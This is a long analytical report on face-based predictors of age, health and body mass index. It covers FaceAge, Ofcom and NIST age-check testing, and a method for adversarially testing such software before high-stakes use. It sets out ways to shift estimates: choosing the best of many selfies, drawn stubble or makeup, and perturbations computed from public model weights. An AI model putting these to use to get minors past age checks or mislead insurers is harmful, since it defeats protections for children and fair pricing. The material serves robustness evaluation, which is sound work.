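A rate of this kind is harder to measure than a face age, because both estimates contain errors. If the first is three years too low and the second three years too high, the patient seems to have aged six years too much. With σ as the standard deviation of the error in each estimate and ρ as the correlation between the two errors, the standard deviation of the error in the difference is

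σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, ρ is zero and the difference is 41% noisier than either estimate. An error that repeats, such as always judging a certain patient to be five years younger than she is, cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. When ρ is above 0.5, the difference is less noisy than a single estimate. Errors caused by lighting, expression or a bad night's sleep remain in the difference because they don't repeat in this way.

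Dividing by the time between the photographs then magnifies whatever noise is left. The lighting test gives an idea of the size of that noise, since Harvard Gazette's description of the software in the new study matches FAHR-FaceAge. When one person was photographed in two different lights, the difference between the two age estimates had a standard deviation of 3.77 years. If the photographs are four years apart, that adds an error of about 0.9 face-years per calendar year to the ageing rate. The error is 3.8 if they are one year apart and 46 if they are 30 days apart. The researchers want to detect an excess of about 0.4. Clinic photographs probably vary less in lighting than those in the test, but even a tenth of that noise would produce an error much larger than 0.4 over a month.

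A noisy measurement can still reveal a difference between large groups, because the errors average out over hundreds of patients. Noise usually pulls a hazard ratio towards 1, which may be why the ratio was lowest for the shortest interval. But the three confidence intervals overlap so much that the apparent rise could be chance. The method looks too noisy to track a single patient over weeks or a few months, although Raymond Mak, one of the study's senior researchers, says it "allows for near real-time tracking of an individual's health".

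It is also unclear what the rate adds to a patient's notes, because growing tumours and harsh treatment both age the face and shorten life. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the study lacked detailed data on disease progression and treatment side effects, and most of the patients were white.

### Choosing the photograph

In all these tests, the pictures differed for reasons unrelated to the estimate. Someone who wants a particular result can take many pictures and submit the best one. If the difference between two pictures' estimates has a standard deviation of 3.77 years, a single picture's estimate has a standard deviation of about 2.7 years. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. A person who takes 20 selfies in varied light and keeps the one with the highest estimate can therefore expect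 to add about five years without makeup or editing, and keeping the one with the lowest estimate takes off as much.

The selection requires a way to see the estimates, which downloadable weights provide. Mass General Brigham's AIM program offers FaceAge's trained weights for download, and Haugg and colleagues promise to release those of FAHR-FaceAge. Public weights let other researchers check the work, but they also give an attacker white-box access, which is enough to compute a perturbation like the one that changed body mass index estimates.

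Haugg and colleagues do not report testing the model on photographs altered to mislead it. During training they varied the colours of the pictures, blurred some and blanked out parts of others. This should help with poor photographs, but these random changes do not replace adversarial training. Anyone with the model's weights and a few hundred public photographs could measure how much a change of one or two grey levels changes the estimated face age.

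### Who would want a different score

In a clinic, the score could influence how much treatment a patient gets. Mak and his colleague Hugo Aerts suggest that a doctor might offer more aggressive treatment to someone who is biologically young and milder treatment to someone of the same age who is frailer. Lee and colleagues write that lung cancer patients with a short life expectancy may gain little from radiotherapy and could be candidates for observation instead. They classed patients with a face age above 85 as very elderly, and 22% of their patients were in that group.

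A patient who wants the full treatment would therefore want to look young. When staff take the photograph, as they did in these studies, the patient can change only their own face. Makeup, a shave or a good night's sleep might help, though few people starting radiotherapy are likely to think of it. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *FaceAge*, the public portal for a research study, lets people upload existing pictures, so they could also alter the image file. A hospital or an insurer with a financial interest in more or less treatment could also gain from a shifted score, and could shift it by changing the lighting.

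Accidental errors are probably a greater danger to patients than deliberate attacks. A wrong estimate could lead a doctor to withhold a treatment that would have helped, and the patient might never learn that the photograph played a part. Mass General Brigham stresses that FaceAge is not a stand-alone diagnostic tool and that a doctor should make the final decision, but this protects patients only if the doctor knows roughly how much the estimate can vary.

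The incentives are clearer in insurance. The Star's *AI tool uses selfies to predict biological age and cancer survival* (2025) notes that such software could tempt life insurers and employers, and quotes Aerts as saying that it should be used only for the patient's benefit. In the study of FaceAge as a biomarker for prognosis, cancer patients who looked at least ten years older than they were had a hazard ratio of 1.26. If that ratio held for healthy applicants, it would mean 26% extra mortality, just above the 25% that the earlier study of medical testing in life insurance treated as worth detecting, but these cancer studies don't show that it does.

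An applicant for life insurance would want to look young and could pick the photograph at home. Someone buying an annuity, which pays an income for life, might prefer to look old, because some insurers pay more to people they expect to die sooner. An insurer that sold both products would have to test the software against attempts to look younger and attempts to look older.

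## Age checks in use and their official tests

Websites already use face-based predictors to decide who gets in, while insurers and hospitals are still only considering whether to rely on them. The *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, counts more than 69 million completed age checks at 32 online services in the UK between July and December 2025, up from 3 million in the previous six months. Ofcom found that these services offered facial age estimation more often than any other method, and that it made up 68% of completed checks on the pornography sites in the sample.

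Official tests measure how accurately such software estimates age from ordinary photographs. Separate tests measure whether a system detects a printed picture or a mask. Neither kind of test covers a real child wearing makeup.

### Where a face decides access

The rise in the UK followed the Online Safety Act. Since July 2025, services that allow pornography have had to keep out under-18s with "highly effective" age checks, which must do more than ask users to type in a date of birth. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024) lists seven methods that can be highly effective: facial age estimation, and checks that use identity documents, digital identity services, bank records, credit cards, mobile phone accounts or email addresses.

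The UK government also plans to ban under-16s from ten of the biggest social media platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat, from March 2027. On 29 October 2026 the regulator, Ofcom, published its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) to show which checks would work at that age. *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the assessment names four: photo ID, bank records, digital identity services and facial age estimation. Estimates from faces can be off by a few years, so Ofcom suggests that platforms back them up with a second method. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Ofcom had already noted that far fewer tools can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old than can tell an adult from a minor.

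Australia introduced its own under-16 rule in December 2025. *Paige Collings's Techdirt Profile* reports that ten platforms must take "reasonable steps" to keep younger children from having accounts, or face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. A government-funded technology trial had found earlier that year that age checks could work in Australia, but that no single method suited every situation. It is less clear how much the platforms use them. The trade body AVPA's page *United Kingdom what does the law require* links to a post headlined as BMJ research confirming that age assurance is not being deployed in Australia. AVPA's members sell these checks, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement.

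The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to protect minors, and in 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how to do this. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) lists age estimation among the methods the guidelines accept. The Commission considers it less strict than checking someone's identity, which it recommends for pornography and gambling.

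### What Ofcom means by highly effective

Ofcom judges an age check by four criteria. Technical accuracy is how well the method determines age in the laboratory, and robustness is how well it does so in actual use. Reliability means the results are reproducible and come from trustworthy evidence. Fairness means avoiding or minimising bias between groups of people. Ofcom sets no maximum error rate for any of the four.

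Robustness is the criterion that matters most for makeup and false beards. Ofcom tells services to guard against workarounds that children can easily access and can reasonably be expected to use, which surely include using an eyebrow pencil.

Services have concentrated on guarding against other tricks. Of the 29 services in Ofcom's sample that used facial age estimation, 25 said they also used liveness detection. Two more used video selfies, and the other two were considering liveness checks. Some services had tested their systems with different devices, cameras and lighting, but few could show that they had systematically tested how well the systems worked once in use.

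Limits on repeated attempts are less common than liveness checks. Eleven services said they withdraw a method after repeated failures, three described a limit on retries, and one described a waiting period. These limits also hinder anyone who keeps taking selfies until one passes.

### NIST's evaluation

NIST runs the largest public test of age estimation software. Developers from any country can submit a program for free, but no more than once every four months. NIST runs each program on its own computers, using photographs the developers never see. It began accepting programs in September 2023, published its first report in May 2024 and last updated the results on 29 July 2026, according to Rijo.

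NIST's test uses about 11 million photographs from four government sources: visa applications made in Mexico, US arrests, US border crossings and applications at immigration offices. The border pictures are probably the closest to a poor selfie. According to NIST, immigration officers took them with webcams, they measure only 240 by 300 pixels, and many show a turned head or a badly lit face. The programs did worse on them than on portraits of the same people from immigration offices.

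NIST reports mean absolute error and the share of estimates that fall within a given number of years of the true age. It also reports two rates that depend on a threshold. For people whose true age is x and a threshold of y years, they are

FPR(x, y) = (x-year-olds estimated to be y or older) / (all x-year-olds tested), where x is below y

FNR(x, y) = (x-year-olds estimated to be younger than y) / (all x-year-olds tested), where x is y or above

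The false positive rate FPR(17, 25), for example, is the share of 17-year-olds whose estimated age is at least 25. The false negative rate is the share of people old enough to pass whose estimated age is below the threshold.

The software has improved. Rijo reports that the lowest mean absolute error on a set of photographs from NIST's 2014 study fell from 4.27 years with 2014 software to 3.08 with 2024 software. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* reports that the six developers' programs in the 2024 report differed significantly in accuracy. In the results of 15 May 2026, a program from Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate with a threshold of 25, at 0.017, give or take 0.010, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. At that rate, about 17 in every 1,000 minors tested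 would pass as 25 or older without trying to fool the software.

Accuracy differs greatly between groups, which overall rates do not show. In the first report, every program made larger errors for women than for men. With a threshold of 25, one program's false positive rate among 17-year-old men was 0.06 for those born in Eastern Europe and 0.84 for those born in West Africa. Wrong dates of birth in the records may explain part of the gap, but a website could not rely on that program to keep out young men born in West Africa.

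NIST also ran the programs on daily self-portraits that one person took in the same way for a decade. Even the most stable program's estimates varied from day to day with a standard deviation of more than two years, and all six programs overestimated the person's age by about five years. If they overestimated a 17-year-old's age by the same amount, they would estimate 22, and a further error of three years would be enough to reach a threshold of 25.

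None of these tests seems to include deliberate attempts to mislead the software. NIST has looked at glasses, expression and head angle, but as ordinary sources of error. People photographed by a border officer or the police also have little reason to try to look older, and they can't keep retaking the picture until they like the result.

NIST tests for deception in a separate programme from age estimation. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) lists the detection of faked presentations under the question "Subversive photo?" and age estimation under "How old? Old enough?" NIST's report on software for detecting fakes dates from September 2023, before the first report on age. A company could do well in both programmes without anyone having tested how a drawn moustache affects its software's age estimates.

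### What the standards measure

Two international standards come up often in this field. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers the detection of presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera something meant to interfere with the system, such as a printed photograph, a video on a screen or a mask. Testers following it sort the attacks by type and calculate two error rates:

attack error rate = (attacks of one type that the system accepts as genuine) / (all attacks of that type)

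genuine error rate = (genuine presentations that the system rejects as attacks) / (all genuine presentations)

Tests report the success rate for each type of attack separately because an average could hide a serious weakness. If a system accepts 1 of 100 printed photographs and 20 of 100 masks, the average is 10.5%, but an attacker will use a mask and succeed 20% of the time. Tests must also report how often the system wrongly rejects genuine users, since a system that rejected everyone would stop every attack.

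Neither rate measures errors in age. A liveness check is right to accept a 12-year-old with drawn stubble, because the child is a live person. The standard defines an attack broadly enough that testers can include makeup, but a system that learned to reject made-up faces would also reject many adults who wear makeup every day, which would raise the genuine error rate. Measuring how far the makeup moves the age estimate would be more useful for an age check.

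ISO/IEC 27566-1 is a framework for age assurance in general, including checks that don't use a face. An assessor using it looks at what a system does, how well it performs, how it protects privacy and security, and whether people find it acceptable. Performance mainly means how often the system puts people on the wrong side of an age limit. Rijo describes ISO/IEC 27566 as a standard in several parts that also covers benchmarking. Because ISO/IEC 27566-1 is not a test procedure, a certificate is informative only if it states which faces the testers used, which threshold they set and which attacks they tried.

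Many services rely on such certificates or on their suppliers' tests. Ofcom is concerned that some services cite a supplier's bias tests without knowing which faces the supplier used or how well those faces represent people in the UK.

### Buffer ages

Because estimates are imprecise, Ofcom advises services to use a buffer age above the legal limit. It calls this a challenge age, after the "Challenge 25" policy in British shops, where staff ask for identification from anyone who looks under 25. With f(x) as the estimated age and T as the buffer age, the rule is

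f(x) ≥ T: let the person in

f(x) < T: ask for another kind of proof

A buffer can guard against some disguises as well as accidental errors. The four simulated cosmetic changes tested by Shen and colleagues added 7.7 years to the estimated age on average. If the software would otherwise estimate a 17-year-old's age correctly, an increase of that size brings the estimate to 24.7, which passes a threshold of 18 but not one of 25.

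However, 7.7 years is an average, and it is only 0.3 years short of the eight that a 17-year-old whose age is correctly estimated needs to gain to reach 25. If individual gains scatter widely and evenly around that average, nearly half of these 17-year-olds would reach 25. A 14-year-old would need to gain 11 years, so the buffer protects younger children better.

Most British services use a threshold below 25. In Ofcom's sample, just under two-thirds of the services that used facial age estimation had a buffer age. The buffer ages ranged from 20 to 25, and the most common was 21. A beard alone added about five years to the estimates of some models that Shen and colleagues tested, which would be enough for a 17-year-old whose age was otherwise estimated correctly to pass at 21.

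Two pornography services also used some estimation software without a buffer. One called its software a "no threshold model", and the other said its software gives a yes-or-no answer for whatever age the law requires. The problem remains because such software still needs a cutoff. Five of the six developers in NIST's first round produced their yes-or-no answers by estimating an age and comparing it with the threshold.

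Young adults bear most of the cost of a buffer. With a threshold of 25, even perfect software would send everyone aged 18 to 24 to a second check, and real software also stops some people over 25 who look young. Raising the threshold further makes this worse. Rijo gives figures for one supplier's program:

| Buffer age | Minors who pass | Adults sent to a second check |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9% | 8.2% |
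| 31 | 0.3% | 19.9% |

Raising the buffer age to 31 stops another 26 of every 1,000 minors and challenges another 117 of every 1,000 adults. If ten adults use a site for each minor who tries to, the site challenges 45 more adults for each extra minor it stops. A pornography site might accept that trade, but a social media platform might not, because many more of its users are young adults.

The second check usually involves a document, a credit card or a phone account, which many people hoped to avoid by showing their face. They have reason to worry, because a 2025 breach at a contractor for the chat platform Discord may have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, which the contractor held to review appeals about age. Other people have no document to show. According to *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026), 150,000 people aged 16 or 17 in the UK have neither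 a passport nor a driving licence. Under the planned ban, a seven-year buffer above 16 would put the threshold at 23, so nearly all teenagers old enough to use social media would need another proof of age.

### How often children get past

The best-known case of 2026 is the 12-year-old with the drawn-on moustache, whose age a platform estimated as 15. CaraComp's *Age Verification for Online Safety Act* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face recognition software, uses the case as a headline and tells parents to treat a pass as only a weak signal. An estimate of 15 is too low for a pornography site or for the planned UK ban. It would get a child past a check only where the limit is 15 or lower, such as the minimum age of 13 on many social media platforms. Nobody has published the software's estimate without the moustache, so it is unclear how much the drawing affected the result.

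Survey estimates of how common evasion is vary widely. Biometric Update's *Basic visual manipulations can fool some FAE, but there's a solution* reports that 46% of the children surveyed by Internet Matters thought age checks were easy to bypass, and 32% said they had bypassed one. In Ofcom's research, 16% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they knew how to get around a check, and 5% said they had done so in the past year.

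Differences between the questions probably explain much of the gap. Internet Matters counted children who had entered a false birthday, which takes no skill and doesn't involve deceiving a camera. Ofcom asked about stronger checks, such as face scans, photo ID and credit cards. Neither result shows how many children used makeup or a drawn moustache. Ofcom warns that children may not admit to evasion, so its figure could be too low. It also says it has no reliable evidence on the scale of the problem.

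Data on teenagers' online activity suggest that self-reports are incomplete. In December 2025, about one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds spent time on dating services that used age checks to keep them out. Some of these services lacked buffer ages or liveness detection and have since begun adding them. The teenagers may also have borrowed an adult's account or asked someone older to complete the check, which better age estimation would not prevent.

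Lavermicocca and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano tested age checks in use on adult websites in four European countries. They found weaknesses throughout these systems, including failures against cheap and widely available attacks.

### Whether stopping casual access is enough

Regulators reply that a check can be useful without being perfect. The legal duty, according to Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties*, is to ensure that children are "not normally able" to encounter pornography. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, said of the planned ban that "motivated children will seek to bypass the restrictions", and compared it to alcohol laws, which haven't ended underage drinking. Ofcom found that some children still try to visit pornography sites, but that in many cases the check seems to deter them. However, nearly half of the pornography sites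 that children visited had no check, so a child who fails a check can often use another site.

This is a fair reply to attacks that need a model's weights and a computed perturbation. It works less well for cosmetics, because drawing on a moustache is a casual attack. Lavermicocca and colleagues add that even a weak check requires every adult who uses the site to hand over sensitive data. They argue that if children can bypass the check with little effort, its benefits may not justify that loss of privacy.

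The other part of the reply is that the face is only one of several signals. Ofcom accepts that no age check can resist evasion completely, as *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* reports, and suggests that platforms run a second check on anyone whose estimated age is too close to the limit. In its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026), Ofcom maintains that highly effective checks work "when implemented properly". AVPA told Ofcom that attacks usually succeed only where a service has switched off or weakened its safeguards. Sarridis and colleagues got about a fifth of children past a threshold of 13 with drawn stubble, but they limit their claim to the visual part of a check and leave open whether other signals would catch the error.

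How much a second signal helps depends on how often it fails for the same children:

share of children who pass both = (share who pass the face check) × (share of those whom the second signal also misses)

If 20% of children pass the face check and the second signal misses 30% of those, 6% of all children pass both checks. But a teenager who wants to seem older may also follow adult accounts and give a false birthday, and then the second signal could miss far more than 30%.

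The most common second signal on social media is age inference, in which a platform guesses a user's age from their activity. Ofcom has "serious doubts" about some of these systems and says they may have failed to identify large numbers of children. It left inference off its list of methods for checking age at sign-up, though platforms could still use it to find under-16s who got past the first check. Within a year of the new ban's start, Ofcom plans to publish research on how children evade it.

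## How to test a face-based predictor for high-stakes decisions

The official tests don't show whether someone can deliberately shift a face-based predictor's estimate, so an insurer or hospital that wants to know has to arrange its own test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) provides much of the method. It is a guide for people who build defences against adversarial changes, written because other researchers had quickly broken most of the published defences. Most of the rest comes from the experiments on faces, whose omissions also show what a test should cover.

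### The decision and who gains from an error

The evaluator should first write down the decision, its threshold and who gains from an error in each direction. People other than the one in the picture may also have a motive to cause an error.

| Use | Example threshold | Who gains if the estimate is too low | Who gains if it is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age check for adult goods | 18 years | Almost nobody | The minor, and a site that earns money from each visitor |
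| Life insurance priced on body mass index | 30 | The applicant, and an agent paid by commission | The insurer, which charges more |
| Cancer treatment guided by face age | 85 years | A patient who wants full treatment | Whoever pays for the treatment |
| Remote pulse check | 100 beats per minute | Someone who needs to be declared fit | Someone who wants a sick note |

The next step is to write a threat model, which states what attackers want, know and can change. Carlini and colleagues insist on one because no experiment could disprove a claim of robustness without it. "Our software resists manipulation" is too vague to test. An easily tested claim would be that an applicant with a phone, some make-up and three attempts can't get a BMI estimate below 30 when their measured BMI is 32.

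Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the system works. A company may rely on a secret only if it can easily replace it and outsiders can't work it out from the system's outputs. A hidden, fixed correction to every estimate fails this test, because someone could find it by comparing enough estimates with known weights.

The test is worth running even if nobody is likely to cheat, because random checks miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a person trying to cause it might find it in an afternoon.

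### Changes that leave the truth alone

The evaluator then lists changes that could affect the estimate but not the true value. The list should cover camera, lighting, grooming (shaving, hair over the jaw), cosmetics and digital edits. The easiest changes should come first, since more people will try them.

Some changes are unsuitable for the test because they alter the quantity being measured. Running up the stairs raises a person's pulse, so software that reports a higher rate afterwards is right. Drinking two litres of water adds 0.7 points to the body mass index of someone 1.70 metres tall. Face age is harder to test as a measure of health because nobody has a true value to compare it with. The effect of a bad night's sleep on the face might be a disturbance, or it might carry a little real information about health. Evaluators can avoid this question by testing only changes that clearly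 have nothing to do with health, such as a different lamp or a shave.

### Pairs, repeats and control edits

The evaluator should photograph each volunteer with and without the change being tested, so that differences between people don't obscure its effect. Each condition needs several photographs, because even two photographs of an unchanged face give different estimates. The evaluator also needs a control that repeats the whole procedure except the change.

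For make-up, the control could be clear gel, applied with the same brush for the same length of time. For a slimming filter, it is the same app with the filter set to zero. An image generator told to change nothing may return the original file, which would reveal little about the side effects of editing. A better control is an irrelevant edit, such as a different shirt colour. The evaluator should run both the control edit and the edit being tested several times, because a generator produces a different picture each time. With real faces, the evaluator should also randomise the order of the conditions, or the effect of afternoon light may be mistaken for an effect of the make-up.

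Suppose that each volunteer has m photographs with the change and m with the control. The effect for person i is

dᵢ = (average estimate with the change) − (average estimate with the control)

If σ is the standard deviation between repeated photographs of the same person in the same condition, the effects will vary even if the change does nothing:

variance of dᵢ = τ² + 2σ²/m

Here τ is how much the true effect varies between people. If σ is 2 points of body mass index, noise alone would give differences between single photographs a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Averaging five photographs per condition reduces that to 1.3. If the measured effects then have a standard deviation of 2.0, τ is √(4 − 1.6), or about 1.5 points, which means the change affects some people more than others.

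### Reporting more than an average

The test report should show the whole distribution of dᵢ, or at least its standard deviation and extremes. It should also count decisions that changed in either direction, which the attack conversion rate doesn't do.

Let b be the number of people who move from below the threshold to above it, and c the number who move the other way. If the change has no consistent direction, b and c should be about equal, and a simple check is

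z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

With 40 people moving up and 10 moving down, z is 4.2, so the change clearly pushes estimates upwards. With 26 up and 24 down, z is only 0.3, but this result still counts against the predictor because 50 decisions changed for no good reason.

Attackers can also choose whichever change suits their own face. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each example separately against all the attacks:

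share beaten = (number of people for whom at least one allowed change works) / (number of people tested)

Separate success rates for each change can leave it very unclear how many people could fool the predictor by choosing whichever change works for them. In the UTKFace test by Sarridis and colleagues, lipstick flipped SigLIP2's decision for 39.5% of correctly classified children, stubble for 21.0%, eye makeup for 7.8% and the moustache for 5.4%. If lipstick also worked for every child helped by the other changes, 39.5% could succeed with at least one of the four. If each change worked for different children, the share would be 73.7%. The published averages aren't enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

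Evaluators should report the same figures for each sex, skin tone and age group, with the worst group's figures in the headline. Those figures need to be read with caution, because the worst of many small groups will look bad partly by chance. Sarridis and colleagues calculated margins of error for their main results by bootstrapping, which means drawing 1,000 new samples from the test data and measuring how much the result varies. Evaluators can do the same for each group, but they should draw people, with all their photographs, rather than single photographs.

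### How many people a test needs

A test without failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 300, the limit p is 0.99%, so a system that completes 300 trials without a failure could still fail about one person in a hundred. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes nearly 3,000 trials without a failure. The evaluator must also decide in advance how many failures to allow, because adding volunteers only after a failure would make the result look better than it is. Showing a failure rate of 1% or less takes 299 trials with no failures, 473 with one, or 628 with two.

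"Independent" is the part that testers are most likely to get wrong. Ten photographs of each of 30 people are not 300 trials, because a face that fools the software once will probably fool it again. With m photographs per person and a correlation of ρ between their results, a rough correction is

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, those 300 photographs are worth about 55 trials, and a clean result only rules out failure rates above roughly 5.5%.

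Making a separate claim about each group takes even more people. With six groups, the evaluator would have to test each at 99.2% confidence to be 95% confident that all six limits hold. That takes 477 people per group.

Retries also weaken the guarantee. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a person who makes 20 attempts has an 18% chance of getting through. The limit also applies only to the attacks in the test, so a more skilful attacker may succeed more often.

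### Attacks built for the system

Standard attack software is a reasonable start, but Carlini and colleagues consider it of very limited use on its own. Its attacks were tuned on other systems and can fail for reasons unrelated to the predictor's safety.

If an insurer's software rounds every estimate to a whole number, a tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the result, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it fails. This problem, called gradient masking, makes the software look robust even though altered photographs can still fool it. The evaluator can avoid the problem by attacking the estimate before it is rounded, by trying many small changes and keeping those that help, or by building the perturbation on a similar model and then trying it on the insurer's software.

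A system that crops and compresses each upload calls for a different adaptation. The attacker can search for one perturbation that works on average over many random versions of the processing:

minimise the average over t of (f(t(x + δ)) − target)²

where each t is a possible combination of crop, resizing and compression. Levin and colleagues suggest a technique of this kind, called expectation over transformation, for designing adversarial make-up. For ordinary cosmetics, the equivalent is to let the testers see each estimate and adjust the make-up before the next photograph. Shen and colleagues name this as a stronger threat than the fixed disguises they tested.

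AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with automatic checks, became a popular benchmark in response to the advice of Carlini and colleagues, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). It is made for classifiers, so to test software that returns a single number, the evaluator would have to replace the attacks' objectives with the estimate itself and try to push the estimate both up and down.

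Several checks show whether the attack is working properly:

- Doubling the number of search steps shouldn't raise the success rate much. If it does, the attacker stopped too early.
- Larger perturbations should succeed more often, and unlimited ones should succeed every time.
- An attack that uses the gradient should beat one that doesn't. The opposite result is strong evidence of gradient masking.
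- Random noise of the same size, tried thousands of times on each picture, should do worse than either.

Carlini and colleagues warn against following their own checklist blindly, because a useless defence could satisfy every item. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows how to go beyond a checklist. For each of thirteen published defences, the researchers searched the original paper for reasons the defence might still fail, then designed an attack around them.

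These tests require access to the model itself. Carlini and colleagues mention an earlier analysis in which the researchers spent five times as long rebuilding defences as attacking them. An insurer that buys a predictor should therefore write test access into the contract. Testers who can only submit photographs will learn what a patient customer could do to fool it, but they won't find the system's worst case.

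### Real faces and the whole process

Digital edits are easy enough to make that testers can screen hundreds of them, but they should then try the ones that change the prediction on real faces. Adult volunteers can wear the make-up or stand under the lamp, provided they consent to the test and to the use of their pictures.

Age checks are hard to test because the people of interest are children. One workaround is to draw the same stubble on adults' faces with a pencil and on their photographs with software. If the digital stubble's effect on each adult's estimated age predicts the pencilled stubble's effect, digital results on children's photographs become more believable. They would still be uncertain, because stubble is less unusual on a 19-year-old than on a child.

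The last test covers the whole process, from the camera app to the final letter. Volunteers apply as ordinary customers would, and the staff don't know which applications are part of the test. Human review deserves particular attention:

wrong decisions that remain = (share the software gets wrong) × (share of those the reviewer misses)

If the software gets 5% of cases wrong and reviewers catch a fifth of those errors, 4% of all cases are still wrong. Reviewers may well do no better if they only look at the same photograph, as the online workers in the Face-to-BMI study did. A reviewer who can ask for a measurement is much more useful. Hiding the software's estimate from some reviewers can also help show whether the others are simply agreeing with it.

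### An insurer with a cut-off at 30

Suppose a life insurer wants to estimate body mass index (BMI) from a selfie and charge the standard price below 30 and more at 30 or above. It decides to tolerate errors of less than two points in either direction. The test therefore uses 300 volunteers whose BMI a nurse has measured at 32 or above and 300 at 28 or below. It uses five photographs of each volunteer per condition.

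| Change | Control | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Different phone and room light | Same phone and light, photographed again | Anyone, by accident |
| Shave, or hair brought over the jaw | Photographed again after the same delay | Anyone, by accident or on purpose |
| Contouring make-up on cheeks and jaw | Clear gel, same brush | Applicant |
| Best of 20 selfies | One of the 20 chosen at random | Applicant |
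| Slimming filter | Same app, filter at zero | Applicant or agent |
| Computed perturbation of up to 2 grey levels | Random noise of the same size | Someone with the model's weights |

The insurer fixes the pass criteria before the test:

- After every change, none of the 300 heavier volunteers gets the standard price and none of the 300 lighter ones pays more. The decision for each volunteer comes from one photograph picked in advance, except in the test of 20 selfies, where the applicant picks. The other photographs serve to measure the spread.
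- Any claim that the system is fair to a particular group rests on enough people from that group.
- The system must settle at least half of all applications without a measurement, since otherwise it saves little.

The controls don't affect whether the system passes. They tell the developer whether to blame the make-up or the camera.

The insurer should test the predictor on unaltered photographs before paying for any make-up, because the predictor would probably fail on those. Manichand and colleagues reported an average error of 3.66 points from the face alone. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation is about 4.6 points. Even without any adversarial change, an applicant whose true index is 32 would then get the standard price 33% of the time, and one at 35 would get it 14% of the time. An applicant at 28 would have a 33% chance of paying too much.

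### Sending borderline cases to the scale

A natural repair is to let the software decide only the clear cases. Conformal prediction is a standard way to find them. The insurer takes 999 people whose index it has measured and who played no part in the training, and calculates the gap between the true and estimated values for each:

rᵢ = |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|

It sorts the gaps and takes the 900th smallest, q. The prediction interval for a new applicant runs from f(x) − q to f(x) + q, and it contains the true value with a probability of at least 90%. The rule is then

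f(x) + q < 30: standard price

f(x) − q ≥ 30: higher price

anything else: weigh and measure the applicant

The guarantee holds even if the errors aren't normally distributed or the model is bad, though a bad model produces a wide interval. With the errors above, q would be about 7.5 points, so the software could give the standard price only when its estimate was below about 22.5, and the higher price only when it was about 37.5 or more. An honest applicant at 32 would get the standard price about 2% of the time instead of 33%.

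The drawback is that most applicants would still have to be measured. If their true values average 27 with a standard deviation of 5, and the errors don't depend on the true value, the software would send 69% of them to be measured, so it would not meet the insurer's requirement to settle half. Using the whole body, with an average error of 2.56 points, would still send 57%. Evaluators should plot how many honest applicants the software refers and how many wrong decisions remain for a range of interval widths. Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar curve for any system that can decline to answer.

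The 90% coverage is also an average over everyone. Coverage could be 95% for one group and 75% for another, and it may be below 90% among the people the software is used to make decisions about. Calibrating each group separately helps with the differences between groups, if the insurer has measurements for enough people in each.

The guarantee does not hold when applicants try to deceive the software. It depends on exchangeability, which means that the new applicant could just as well have been one of the 999. Someone who alters a photograph to get a low estimate violates that assumption. Take an applicant whose true and estimated values are both 33. In the earlier example of a computed perturbation, the estimate moved by about 4 points for each grey level, so a change of three levels would lower it to about 21. The interval would then run from 13.5 to 28.5, which misses the true value, and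 the software would offer the standard price with no sign of uncertainty. Submitting the lowest-scoring of 20 selfies also violates the assumption, though with a smaller effect.

The insurer might not notice. If 2% of applicants did this successfully, overall coverage would fall only from 90% to about 88%. Widening the interval restores the guarantee if the insurer can prove that no allowed change moves the estimate by more than s points:

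f(x) − q − s to f(x) + q + s

With s at 8 points, though, the software could offer the standard price only when the estimate was below 14.5, which rules out practically everyone. Adversarial training might reduce s, but it would make the estimates somewhat less accurate. A simpler precaution is to measure a random sample of the applicants the software has approved. The sample has to be random because people who cheat will look like easy cases.

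### Compared with a scale

The obvious alternative is to weigh everybody. For someone 1.70 metres tall with a body mass index of 30, errors of one kilogram in weight and one centimetre in height can together shift the index by about 0.7 points.

| | Photograph alone | Photograph, with borderline cases measured | Scale and height measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an honest applicant at 32 gets the standard price | 33% | 2% | Close to zero |
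| Applicants who need measuring | None | 69% | All |
| What a trick can gain | 8 points from a perturbation of 2 grey levels | The same, for anyone it puts in a clear case | About 1 point from shoes 3 cm high |

People can cheat a scale too, but not by much. An applicant with a BMI of 32 who kept those shoes on would still measure almost 31, and a nurse would probably ask the applicant to take them off.

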